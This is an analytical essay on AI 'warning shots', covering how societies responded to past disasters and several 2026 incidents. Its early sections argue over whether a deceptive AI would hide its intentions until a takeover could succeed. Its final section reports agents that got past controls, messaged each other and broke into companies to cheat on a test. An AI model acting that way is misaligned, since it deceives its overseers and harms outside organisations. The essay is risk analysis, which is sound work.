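But failures might not keep coming at a steady rate. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argued that an AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities grew smoothly. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious until it was very sure it could hide everything. Operators might even be pleased with an earlier system that had learned to avoid whatever they disapproved of. On this account, a slow takeoff would give many warnings about clumsy systems but few about deliberate deception, which is the more serious danger.

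Yudkowsky's argument assumes that AI systems can accurately judge what they can hide. In a slow takeoff, companies would release many systems of intermediate ability, and some of those systems might misjudge this and get caught. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect fewer warnings than steady progress seems likely to produce, but not to expect none.

More warnings can also make each one less alarming. The companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies predicts that when AI systems try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and that by the time they succeed it will be too late. Suppose the damage from AI failures doubles every year, and people compare each year with the average of the previous three. Every year will look about 3.4 times as bad as what they are used to, even though the damage will grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

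The value of repeated warnings therefore depends on how quickly people get used to them. Suppose the first warning has a 10% chance of provoking an adequate response. If every later warning has the same chance, ten warnings have a 65% chance of provoking one. If each warning is half as likely to work as the one before, the chance falls to 19%, and a single large shock with a 25% chance would do better. Nobody has measured how quickly people get used to AI failures, so we can't say which case is closer to the truth. Moore and colleagues' finding about the weather suggests that people adapt within several years, but they may adapt more slowly to events that kill someone.

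Small failures can be useful even when the public ignores them, because engineers can study them. After an aircraft crash, investigators work out in detail what went wrong. A slow takeoff would give AI researchers more failures to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can learn as much as aircraft investigators do. When a model misbehaves, they write, its makers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Chatbots were still flattering users excessively in August 2025, months after several widely reported cases had ended in psychosis or suicide. Researchers might find better methods with more time, but not from more failures alone.

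The public's reaction can jump even when its cause grows steadily, as Yudkowsky argued with the example of 11 September 2001. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people, and the United States responded mainly by prosecuting the bombers. The 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000, and the United States invaded Afghanistan within a month.

A gradual transition can also contain shocks, which weakens the case for an abrupt one. A country that loses its jobs over fifteen years might still have its first hundred deaths caused by an AI system in the third year, with twelve years left to respond. An abrupt transition makes an economic shock more certain, but it leaves less time to act on any shock that occurs.

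### Whether AI systems would fail together

A slow takeoff gives useful warning only if some AI systems fail before others. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that advanced systems would probably be so alike that they would fail together. Training an advanced system is expensive, so most users would run copies of the same few. Companies would also imitate what worked for competitors and use existing systems to help build new ones. If the first advanced AI deceived its makers undetected, most of the others would probably be deceptive too. They could wait and turn against people simultaneously, at a point when recovery was impossible.

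Suppose a hundred AI systems each have a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the chances are independent, about ten will be dangerous, and people will almost certainly have some bad examples to learn from. If all hundred are copies of one system, there is a 90% chance that none is dangerous and a 10% chance that every one is. The average is ten dangerous systems in both cases, but with copies people don't get to see some fail while others work properly.

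Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed. He thought AI systems could end up with different goals because companies adapt them to very different tasks. Humans are built very much alike, and they still quarrel and betray one another. Unless the combined ability of AI systems suddenly jumped, he expected people to discover smaller deceptions first. A deceptive AI might be too incompetent to hide its plan, it might take a risk because its makers were about to replace it, or a researcher might expose it.

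Kokotajlo argued that warnings could fail to appear even without a sudden jump in capabilities. He distinguished three AI abilities that could each improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If AI became good at deception and judgement first, it wouldn't attempt a takeover until it was likely to win. He compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors hide their intentions until enough of them are ready, so the captain may get no warning even though their discontent has grown steadily.

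Shah accepted that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed, but he thought smaller deceptions should come earlier, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo replied that the company would probably discover the trick and shut the AI down, which would give the AI a reason not to try it.

They also used the term "warning shot" differently. Kokotajlo meant something that killed people or cost millions of dollars, because he thought only serious harm would convince those who had ignored other evidence. Shah included laboratory results, such as a well-known one in which an AI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to score points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. He thought politicians would respond to agreement among experts, and that a convincing laboratory result might be enough to create that agreement.

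Shah then gave rough probabilities for several levels of harm. He assumed that capability wouldn't jump, and that people still wouldn't have solved the problem when AI systems capable of that level of harm were doing a significant amount of work. He gave a 95% chance of deception that did minor damage, such as an assistant falsely claiming it couldn't use a scheduling tool. He gave 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement, and 60% for a major event, such as an AI blowing up a building after hiding its plan from everyone. He gave 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world, mostly because he couldn't rule it out.

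Shah's figures were guesses, and nobody else in the exchange gave any. They fit later events reasonably well, since the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were comparable to crimes. But the figures fall as the harm grows, so the warnings people are most likely to get are also the easiest to ignore. Under Hubinger's argument, a slow takeoff may also not help much if a few nearly identical systems do most of the work. A government that wanted earlier warnings might therefore care about how varied AI systems are, as well as how quickly they improve.

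### Eight conditions for a successful warning

In 2026 several writers who favour an immediate halt to the development of more general AI listed eight conditions needed for a warning shot to produce an effective response.

1. *Likely*: the event is plausible, given what we know now.
2. *Timely*: it happens while people can still prevent the greater danger.
3. *Visceral*: it makes a strong impression.
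4. *Sudden*: it happens, or people feel its effects, within a short time.
5. *Unexpected*: the people it needs to persuade didn't foresee it, so they have to reconsider their beliefs.
6. *Attributed to AI*: people believe AI caused it, whether or not AI did.
7. *Producing backlash*: it turns people against further AI development, instead of making them want more AI.
8. *With a response available*: somebody influential already has a workable policy to propose.

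An abrupt event has the advantage of being sudden and is often more visceral, but a gradual transition makes it easier to get a warning in time. Speed has less effect on the backlash or on whether a good policy is ready.

Elmore, the campaigner who rejects hoping for disasters, argues that an event serves as a warning only to people who already understand what it would mean. She imagines an AI that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has moved on. Campaigners could prevent this confusion by explaining the danger beforehand, but the event must also be unexpected, and one they have predicted for years may surprise nobody. Perhaps the public needs to know that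 such an event could happen without expecting it to happen soon.

The paper applies its framework's conditions, except the availability of a response, to a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help. Such a pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and according to the paper, existing AI already makes it possible for more people to develop a dangerous pathogen. But it might not be timely, because governments could be so busy with the pandemic that they let AI companies continue past the point of no return.

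Tracing the pathogen to an AI model would be difficult too. The AI company may not have kept the records that could link its model to the pathogen, or may prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models, or use an open model that no company monitors.

The public might blame AI for the pandemic and still not turn against the technology. Doctors would probably use AI to develop treatments, and governments might want better AI to detect the next outbreak. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to argue that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, companies could say that a more intelligent model would have recognised the trick, and use the pandemic as a reason to speed up AI development.

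An attack on critical infrastructure has different weaknesses as a warning shot. Criminals and governments have carried out such attacks for years, so another one is likely. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but people outside the security community hardly remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. According to the framework, disruption to everyday life makes a bigger impression than technical sophistication.

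They think investigators would find it easier to attribute an infrastructure attack to AI. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly the attackers had written code was a clear sign that they had used AI. But cyberattacks are so familiar that another might surprise nobody unless it was unusually severe or AI had played an unusually large part. If attacks became slightly worse each year, perhaps no single attack would force people to react.

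A backlash is also doubtful, because people might want AI to defend them against AI. In 2025, after finding attackers using its Claude model, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to them also made it crucial for defence. If a foreign government were behind an attack, the public would probably blame that government and might want its own country to build stronger AI as quickly as possible. The framework suggests that people could eventually lose faith in AI defences if the attacks continued, though by then there might be little time left.

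The writers leave job losses for future research, but we can apply the same conditions to the two imagined countries that lose 16 million jobs. In the country that loses them in one year, the losses would be sudden and visceral, and people would probably blame AI for them. Losses spread over fifteen years would be gradual, and most people would not find them visceral.

Job losses might produce a stronger backlash than a pandemic or a cyberattack. A frightened public can ask for more AI to fight a virus or a hacker, but a worker who has lost her job to AI has less reason to think more AI will bring it back. But some people would gain from cheaper services and higher profits, and governments might want the tax revenue.

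Mass layoffs would be less of a surprise, because many workers already worry about losing their jobs to technology, though the size or speed of the losses could still shock them. How much time remains to respond depends on the kind of AI that caused the layoffs. If businesses suddenly adopted AI with modest abilities, there might be years to respond. There may be much less time in the case Imas and colleagues model, where layoffs happen because AI systems have learned to work together without people.

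As the previous section explained, most of the available responses address unemployment rather than loss of control. A legislature that had to act within weeks would probably choose among policies that were ready. Advocates who wanted it to limit dangerous AI would need to have drafted those limits and found supporters for them before the layoffs began.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

Even a very large AI disaster might not persuade sceptics that AI threatens humanity's survival. One writer on warning shots reported that if a series of AI disasters killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, but 0.25% was the answer to a different question.

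Rosenberg and colleagues worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with eleven people who were sceptical about the risk from AI and eleven who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, then how likely various events were by 2030 and what their estimate of the risk would be if each one happened.

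| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance that it happens | Sceptics' risk estimate if it does | Concerned group's risk estimate if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warning shot" | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| "Escalating warning shots" | 0.20% | 0.32% | 37% |
| Second version of "escalating warning shots" | 0.25% | 1.30% | 17% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 25% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 25% |

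All the figures are medians. If none of these events happened, the sceptics' estimate would stay at about 0.10%. The 0.25% was their answer to the question that Rosenberg and colleagues labelled "warning shot". For "escalating warning shots", which meant two events with large and increasing numbers of deaths, their answer was 0.32% in one version and 1.30% in the other. The difference between the versions is a good reason not to rely on any single figure, especially one from eleven people.

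Sceptics who start with a 0.10% estimate of extinction risk can't consistently expect to become much more worried, but this doesn't explain why they would move so little after a disaster. Someone who gives the disaster a 3% chance could consistently raise a 0.10% estimate to as much as 3.3% if it happened. For a disaster with a 0.20% chance, the limit would be 50%. The sceptics' answers were far below both limits, so they must have thought that even a deadly AI disaster would be only weak evidence about extinction.

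The sceptics look stubborn mainly because their initial estimate was so low. In proportion, a "warning shot" would raise their estimate more than the concerned group's. The sceptics' estimate would become two and a half times as high, while the concerned group's would rise from 22% to 32%, or about one and a half times as high.

The question also covered only extreme outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A person could become terrified that AI would kill millions of people without changing their answer much.

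The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, four times their estimate after a "warning shot". Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, explains that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A well-designed test could therefore persuade them more than a disaster would, without having to hurt anyone, and a slow takeoff leaves more time to run such tests.

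Rapid economic growth would leave both groups' median estimates unchanged. The participants weren't asked about mass layoffs, which might affect their estimates differently, but the result supports the suspicion that people learn mainly about the economy from an economic shock. It is another reason to doubt that hardship would lead to action against loss of control, as premise 4 requires.

The concerned group's answers somewhat support the idea that alarm can help. In the second version of "escalating warning shots", their estimate would fall from about 23% to 17%. Some of them may have expected the disasters to provoke a strong response, although the group's estimate rose in the first version. Six concerned participants also lowered their estimates during the study. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release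 of GPT-4, an increase in attention that did not require any deaths.

Sceptics may support a protective response without changing their estimates. Many of them thought their figures were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high to accept.

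## What societies did after sudden disasters

What societies have done after real disasters is stronger evidence than forecasts of how people would react to one, like those Rosenberg and colleagues collected. The case for an abrupt AI transition assumes that a shock leads to action (premise 3) and that the action reduces the danger of losing control of AI (premise 4). Governments have often acted after sudden disasters, but they have much less reliably chosen actions that made people safer.

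### How a disaster becomes a law

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why governments ignore some problems for years and then suddenly act. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes its three mostly separate streams: officials come to see something as a problem, experts and campaigners work out proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly and a proposal has a chance of being adopted. A crisis can open the window, but somebody must already have a workable proposal, and politicians must want to adopt it.

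Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, gave it a narrower, measurable definition. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) describe it in *During Disaster*, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, it affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. Birkland (1998) adds in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that organised groups often fight over an event afterwards, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it.

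Even an abrupt loss of 16 million jobs would fit this definition badly. It would take a year and affect the whole country, and employers would know about it before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues noticed similar problems in applying the definition to Covid-19, and suggest sorting events by how quickly harm builds up and how long it lasts.

The harm from Covid built up fast and lasted a long time. Such an event can open several policy windows, but governments tend to use them for relief because people are still suffering. Congress passed eleven Covid laws between March and August 2020. They paid for testing and treatment, supported incomes and businesses, and loosened the rules of existing programmes. None was meant to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues, writing during the crisis, expected larger reforms once it was over.

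Job losses spread over fifteen years are more like the avian influenza outbreak that began in 2003, which went on for years without becoming a pandemic. Cases rose slowly, and American officials used the time to revise their plans for health emergencies and the liability rules for vaccine makers. In these two cases, the slow danger led to more preparation than the fast one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if abrupt dangers provoked a stronger protective response. But the preparations were modest and did not make the United States ready for Covid.

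DeLeo and colleagues also report that policy windows seldom open after a single event and more often open after repeated experience of the same problem. Suddenness can help officials escape blame, since they can claim that nobody could have seen the event coming. School shootings show how attention can fail to produce a law. Each one puts guns back on the agenda, and groups on every side then fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

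Signé describes a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff that bears directly on premise 4. Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what Congress discussed when the topic was the economy, but not when it was ethics. This supports the earlier suspicion that mass layoffs would mainly draw Congress's attention to the economy.

### Thalidomide and a waiting bill

Around 1960, doctors in many countries prescribed the sedative thalidomide, often to pregnant women. More than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities, according to an estimate that the US Food and Drug Administration repeats. American families mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, refused to approve the drug. The drug's American distributor had still given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials.

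Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. According to the FDA, he was interested in high prices and misleading advertising. By the summer of 1962 his bill was losing support, and he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it. A newspaper published Kelsey's story on 15 July, and President Kennedy signed the bill 87 days later, on 10 October. The law required companies to prove that a new drug was safe and effective before selling it. Previously, they could sell it if the FDA didn't act to stop them within 60 days.

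The 1962 US drug law that followed the thalidomide disaster is the best example of what people hope an AI shock would do. All three of Kingdon's streams met, and the resulting system of drug approval has lasted for more than sixty years. But the law's most famous requirement, proof that a drug works, came from Kefauver's campaign against false advertising. It would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients, though other economists attributed part of the decline to other causes.

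The country with the most thalidomide victims responded more slowly than one with far fewer. Thousands of the affected children were born in West Germany, where a company had developed the drug. West Germany tightened its testing rules in 1964, but didn't pass a law requiring full proof of safety and effectiveness for approval until 1976. The United States had far fewer victims but acted within three months because Congress already had a bill before it. If the amount of harm had been the main cause of protective laws, West Germany would have acted first.

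The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a similar case. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and covered a famous wilderness in oil. Congress had argued about oil spills for years without agreeing on a law, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. DeLeo and colleagues credit the act with substantially changing how the country prevents and responds to spills.

### Safer reactors, and fewer of them

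In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on people's health. The companies that ran American reactors realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all, and that year they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Regulators demanded better training and clearer control rooms. Unplanned shutdowns, a rough sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Companies also stopped ordering new reactors, although rising costs had already been driving orders down for several years.

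The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and a group of United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to the radiation might eventually die of it. By September governments had agreed on two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same design. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990.

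After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Japan set up a more independent regulator. Germany went much further, although it had no comparable risk of tsunamis. Its government had decided only the previous autumn to keep its reactors open for longer. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and at the end of June parliament voted to close all seventeen by the end of 2022. (The last three closed in April 2023.)

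The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's exit from nuclear power cost the country between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Power stations burned more coal to replace the lost electricity, and most of the cost comes from deaths caused by the extra air pollution. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated roughly 1,100 such deaths a year. The totals depend on uncertain estimates of how pollution harms people and the monetary value of a life, but they concluded that the exit could pass a cost-benefit test only if policymakers greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents.

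Kingdon's account fits the German exit as well as the American drug law. The accident supplied the problem, an important state election was two weeks away, and a proposal was ready because an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. A policy window helps whichever proposal is ready, good or bad. After the same accident, Britain reviewed its reactors and kept its plans to build more.

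Germany decided to abandon a profitable technology within four months of a foreign accident, which might encourage campaigners who want AI development to stop. Whether such a decision is a mistake or a sensible precaution depends on how dangerous the technology is, and many campaigners think advanced AI is far more dangerous than a reactor. But closing German reactors removed the risk they posed, whereas an uncontrolled AI system built abroad could still harm a country that had given up advanced AI.

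### A response that outgrew the danger

Some government responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 were well targeted. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, which made the attack much harder to repeat. Mark Stewart and John Mueller, who study the costs of security, estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life they were expected to save. Their estimate for armed air marshals, which the government also expanded after the attacks, was about $180 million per life.

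Other measures had less to do with the September 11 attacks. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days, giving the government wide surveillance powers, many of which officials had wanted before the attacks. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2021 that the wars fought since the attacks had cost the country about $8 trillion and directly killed around 900,000 people, about 300 times as many as the attacks.

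The response also drew effort away from other dangers. According to figures in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. These figures exclude new grants to fire departments, most of which were for terrorism preparedness. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. Birkland (2009) notes that the apparent failure to cope with the hurricane came after the country had remade much of its emergency management in response to the attacks.

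Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that official reports on the lessons of a disaster are often written to prove that somebody has acted, partly because of pressure to "do something". He adds that it is hard to check whether anyone has learned anything. After an AI disaster, a government could publish such a report, open a new office and issue a list of principles without restricting AI companies' most dangerous work.

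### Sputnik and the race it sped up

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but Americans understood that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities. They had known about earlier Soviet advances, including the hydrogen bomb, with much less alarm, but this visible event made those advances seem important.

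Congress responded to Sputnik by creating the space agency NASA and, in September 1958, passing the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science teaching and student loans. Supporters of federal education funding had been trying to pass similar bills for years, and Sputnik let them present the spending as defence. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, was about three times its pre-launch level.

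The same fear sped up the arms race. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a "missile gap". American intelligence later concluded that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles able to reach the United States. By 1967 the United States had more than a thousand that could reach the Soviet Union.

Sputnik is the most worrying precedent for AI because the response increased the danger of nuclear war, at least in the short run, even though premises 2 and 3 both held. The public noticed the event, correctly identified who was responsible and got a vigorous response. Something similar has already happened with AI on a small scale. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and many people took the release as a reason for American companies to hurry.

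### What voters reward

Politicians have a further reason to prefer relief to prevention. Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. They looked at changes within each county, so lasting differences between places such as Florida and Nebraska could not explain the result.

Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet they estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the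 government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not spending on shared purposes such as clearing debris. After mass layoffs, a president would therefore have a strong electoral reason to send people money, as happened during Covid, but hardly any to fund AI testing. If testing prevented a catastrophe, voters would not notice or thank the government for it.

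Other researchers are less pessimistic about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, which concludes that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparedness. If so, politicians don't realise they could win votes by preparing for disasters. However, people may like the idea of preparedness without changing their vote because of it.

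Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino surveyed Americans and found that people who had lived through more natural disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who had lived through few. According to WashU's (2021) report on the study, people opposed such spending because they lacked information about its advantages over relief. This is evidence against the idea that hardship will teach the public to demand prevention, and it suggests that campaigners might achieve more by explaining why prevention works.

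### Covid and risky virus research

Some scientists alter viruses to make them more infectious or more deadly, in order to learn how dangerous strains might arise. Critics of this "gain-of-function" research fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, used it to test whether governments heed warnings. (So8res is the online name of Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author.)

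Soares had told colleagues early in 2021 to treat the pandemic as a practice run for AI. Covid had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. Few people had a stake in gain-of-function research, and governments funded much of it, so they could stop funding it. He thought AI would be much harder to restrain, because companies expect enormous profits from it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if campaigners couldn't get gain-of-function research stopped straight after a pandemic, they shouldn't expect to get AI restrained after an AI disaster. By October 2022, he wrote, they had achieved "approximately nothing". He also doubted that it would make enough difference if, in twenty years, people worried about these risks had more senior jobs in government.

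Kokotajlo replied that Covid is only one example, and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He thought there might be a 10% chance of governments behaving sensibly about AI. Readers then suggested examples of success: the bans on chemical weapons and CFCs, the limited spread of nuclear weapons, the American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War, the repair of the Y2K bug and the search for dangerous asteroids. These cases show that governments can handle serious technical dangers. But the last two are poor evidence that disasters make governments competent, because engineers fixed the Y2K bug before it could do much damage and no asteroid had destroyed a city.

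Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. For example, armies had found chemical weapons less useful than they expected, and manufacturers could replace CFCs. A commenter called Mau offered nuclear weapons as a counterexample, since many governments have had good reason to want them. Another commenter replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and had enough power over smaller countries to do it. The same method could work for AI if the United States and China both came to fear it, but for now each has more reason to want advanced AI than to give it up.

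Hubinger and Shah objected that Soares was looking at the wrong audience. They had always hoped that a warning shot would persuade AI companies and researchers, a smaller group that already knows about the risk. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, tried to estimate the overall value of warnings. He gave a 75% chance that at least one would happen, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have enough influence to carry out the plan, and 5% that the plan would then turn a doomed world into a flourishing one. Multiplied together, these come to 0.66%. The last step lowers the total most, since on his figures even a movement with a good plan and enough influence would have only a 5% chance of success after a warning. He still thought 0.66% was high for something that might decide humanity's future.

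American policy has changed a good deal since then. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern such as China. In May 2024 the White House published stricter rules for reviewing dangerous experiments, which took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had ordered officials to replace them. His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of studies, and some scientists complained that many of them were harmless. The White House missed the order's September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

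"Approximately nothing" is therefore out of date, but the delay supports Soares's argument. The pause came more than five years after the pandemic began, long enough for AI capability to double fifteen times at the four-month rate. It also applied only to federal funding, so privately funded work could continue. Politics influenced the timing as much as the disaster did, since the new administration believed that the virus had come from a laboratory.

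The analogy with Covid is weakened by the unsettled origin of the virus, because the pandemic never clearly showed that gain-of-function research was dangerous. A much smaller scare had been more effective at prompting restrictions. In October 2014 the United States paused funding for some gain-of-function research after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and influenza, although nobody fell ill. The mistakes were undeniable, and scientists had been arguing about the research since 2011. The pause lasted until December 2017.

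### The disasters people forget

These cases are a biased sample, since people remember a disaster partly because of the response to it. Suppose 10 of 100 disasters lead to strong protection, and people remember all 10 of those but only 5 of the other 90. Then two-thirds of the disasters they remember led to strong protection, although only a tenth of all the disasters did.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 675,000 Americans, far more than all the other disasters in this section combined, excluding Covid, but Congress did very little to prepare for another. In July 1979, less than four months after Three Mile Island, a dam broke at a uranium mill in Church Rock, New Mexico, and released more than 90 million gallons of radioactive water into a river that Navajo families used for their animals. It was the largest such spill in American history by volume, but few people outside the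 region have heard of it, and it affected national policy much less than Three Mile Island did.

Healy and Malhotra's study is less affected by this problem because it covers the natural disasters in a national database that includes anything causing at least $50,000 of damage, rather than starting from famous events. When a county suffered more damage, it received significantly more relief but not significantly more spending on preparedness. Most of those disasters were small, and an exceptional one might have a different effect. But the study is better evidence of what usually happens after a shock than a list of memorable laws.

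### When a shock led to protection

A proposal of some kind existed before each of the main responses.

| Shock | Response | Time taken | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of thalidomide, July 1962 | Stricter US drug law | 87 days | Kefauver's bill |
| *Exxon Valdez* spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Bills stuck in Congress |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | German vote to close all reactors | 111 days | A phase-out law from 2002 |
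| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act | 45 days | Surveillance powers that officials wanted |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | National Defense Education Act | 11 months | Stalled bills on federal aid to education |
| Covid, declared a pandemic in March 2020 | US pause in funding risky virus research | More than 5 years | Rules from an earlier pause |

Having a proposal ready helps explain why a government acts, but it is not evidence that the action makes people safer. Speed is not a sign of quality either, since the Patriot Act was the quickest response in the table.

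The shocks that led to good protection had other things in common besides a proposal that was already waiting. Investigators could trace the harm to something specific, such as a pill, a ship or a confusing control room. Companies could fix the problem and stay in business, and after Three Mile Island they had their own reasons to want it fixed. The immediate emergency was over, or mostly happening somewhere else, so officials could think about the next accident. No foreign rival seemed about to benefit from caution. The shock of Sputnik, by contrast, was that a rival had got ahead, and the United States responded by going faster. Good protection didn't require much suffering at home, as the American responses to thalidomide and Three Mile Island show.

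The sudden loss of 16 million jobs would meet few of these conditions. People could probably trace it to AI, but the emergency would continue for years, employers would not want to give up the savings, and politicians would worry about falling behind China. An accident in which an AI system escaped its makers' control would be more likely to provoke a protective response, if investigators could tie it to a practice that companies could afford to change. Such an accident could also happen in a gradual transition.

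## The response to AI agents' break-ins in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, escaped their maker's controls and attacked another company. Nobody died and the direct damage was slight, so the episode can't show what would follow a disaster. But it does test premises 2 to 5, which range from whether people notice and assign blame to whether they act in time.

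OpenAI had loosened some of its models' safeguards to measure how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and contacted one another without permission. They then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, mainly to cheat on the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and no human had directed them to do it.

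On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The case of the Australian Medicare portal followed in September. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists an Australian government data portal among them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

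### Who noticed, and when

People had little trouble blaming AI. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, though it didn't know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. OpenAI also publicly called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

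But the public could notice only what the companies disclosed. Anthropic's earliest breaches went unreported for about three months. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet and leaving one another messages. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the messages or understand their importance, and the tests soon resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

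These events inside an AI company give some support to premise 1, that gradual change goes unanswered. Small failures over several weeks led to little more than repairs, while an attack on an outside company led to a full investigation. But the people with the power to stop the tests hadn't connected the small failures, so a rule requiring staff to report every escape to senior managers might have prompted a stronger response without any attack.

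### What the companies did

OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) says Anthropic halted tests of its models' hacking abilities on outside systems and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

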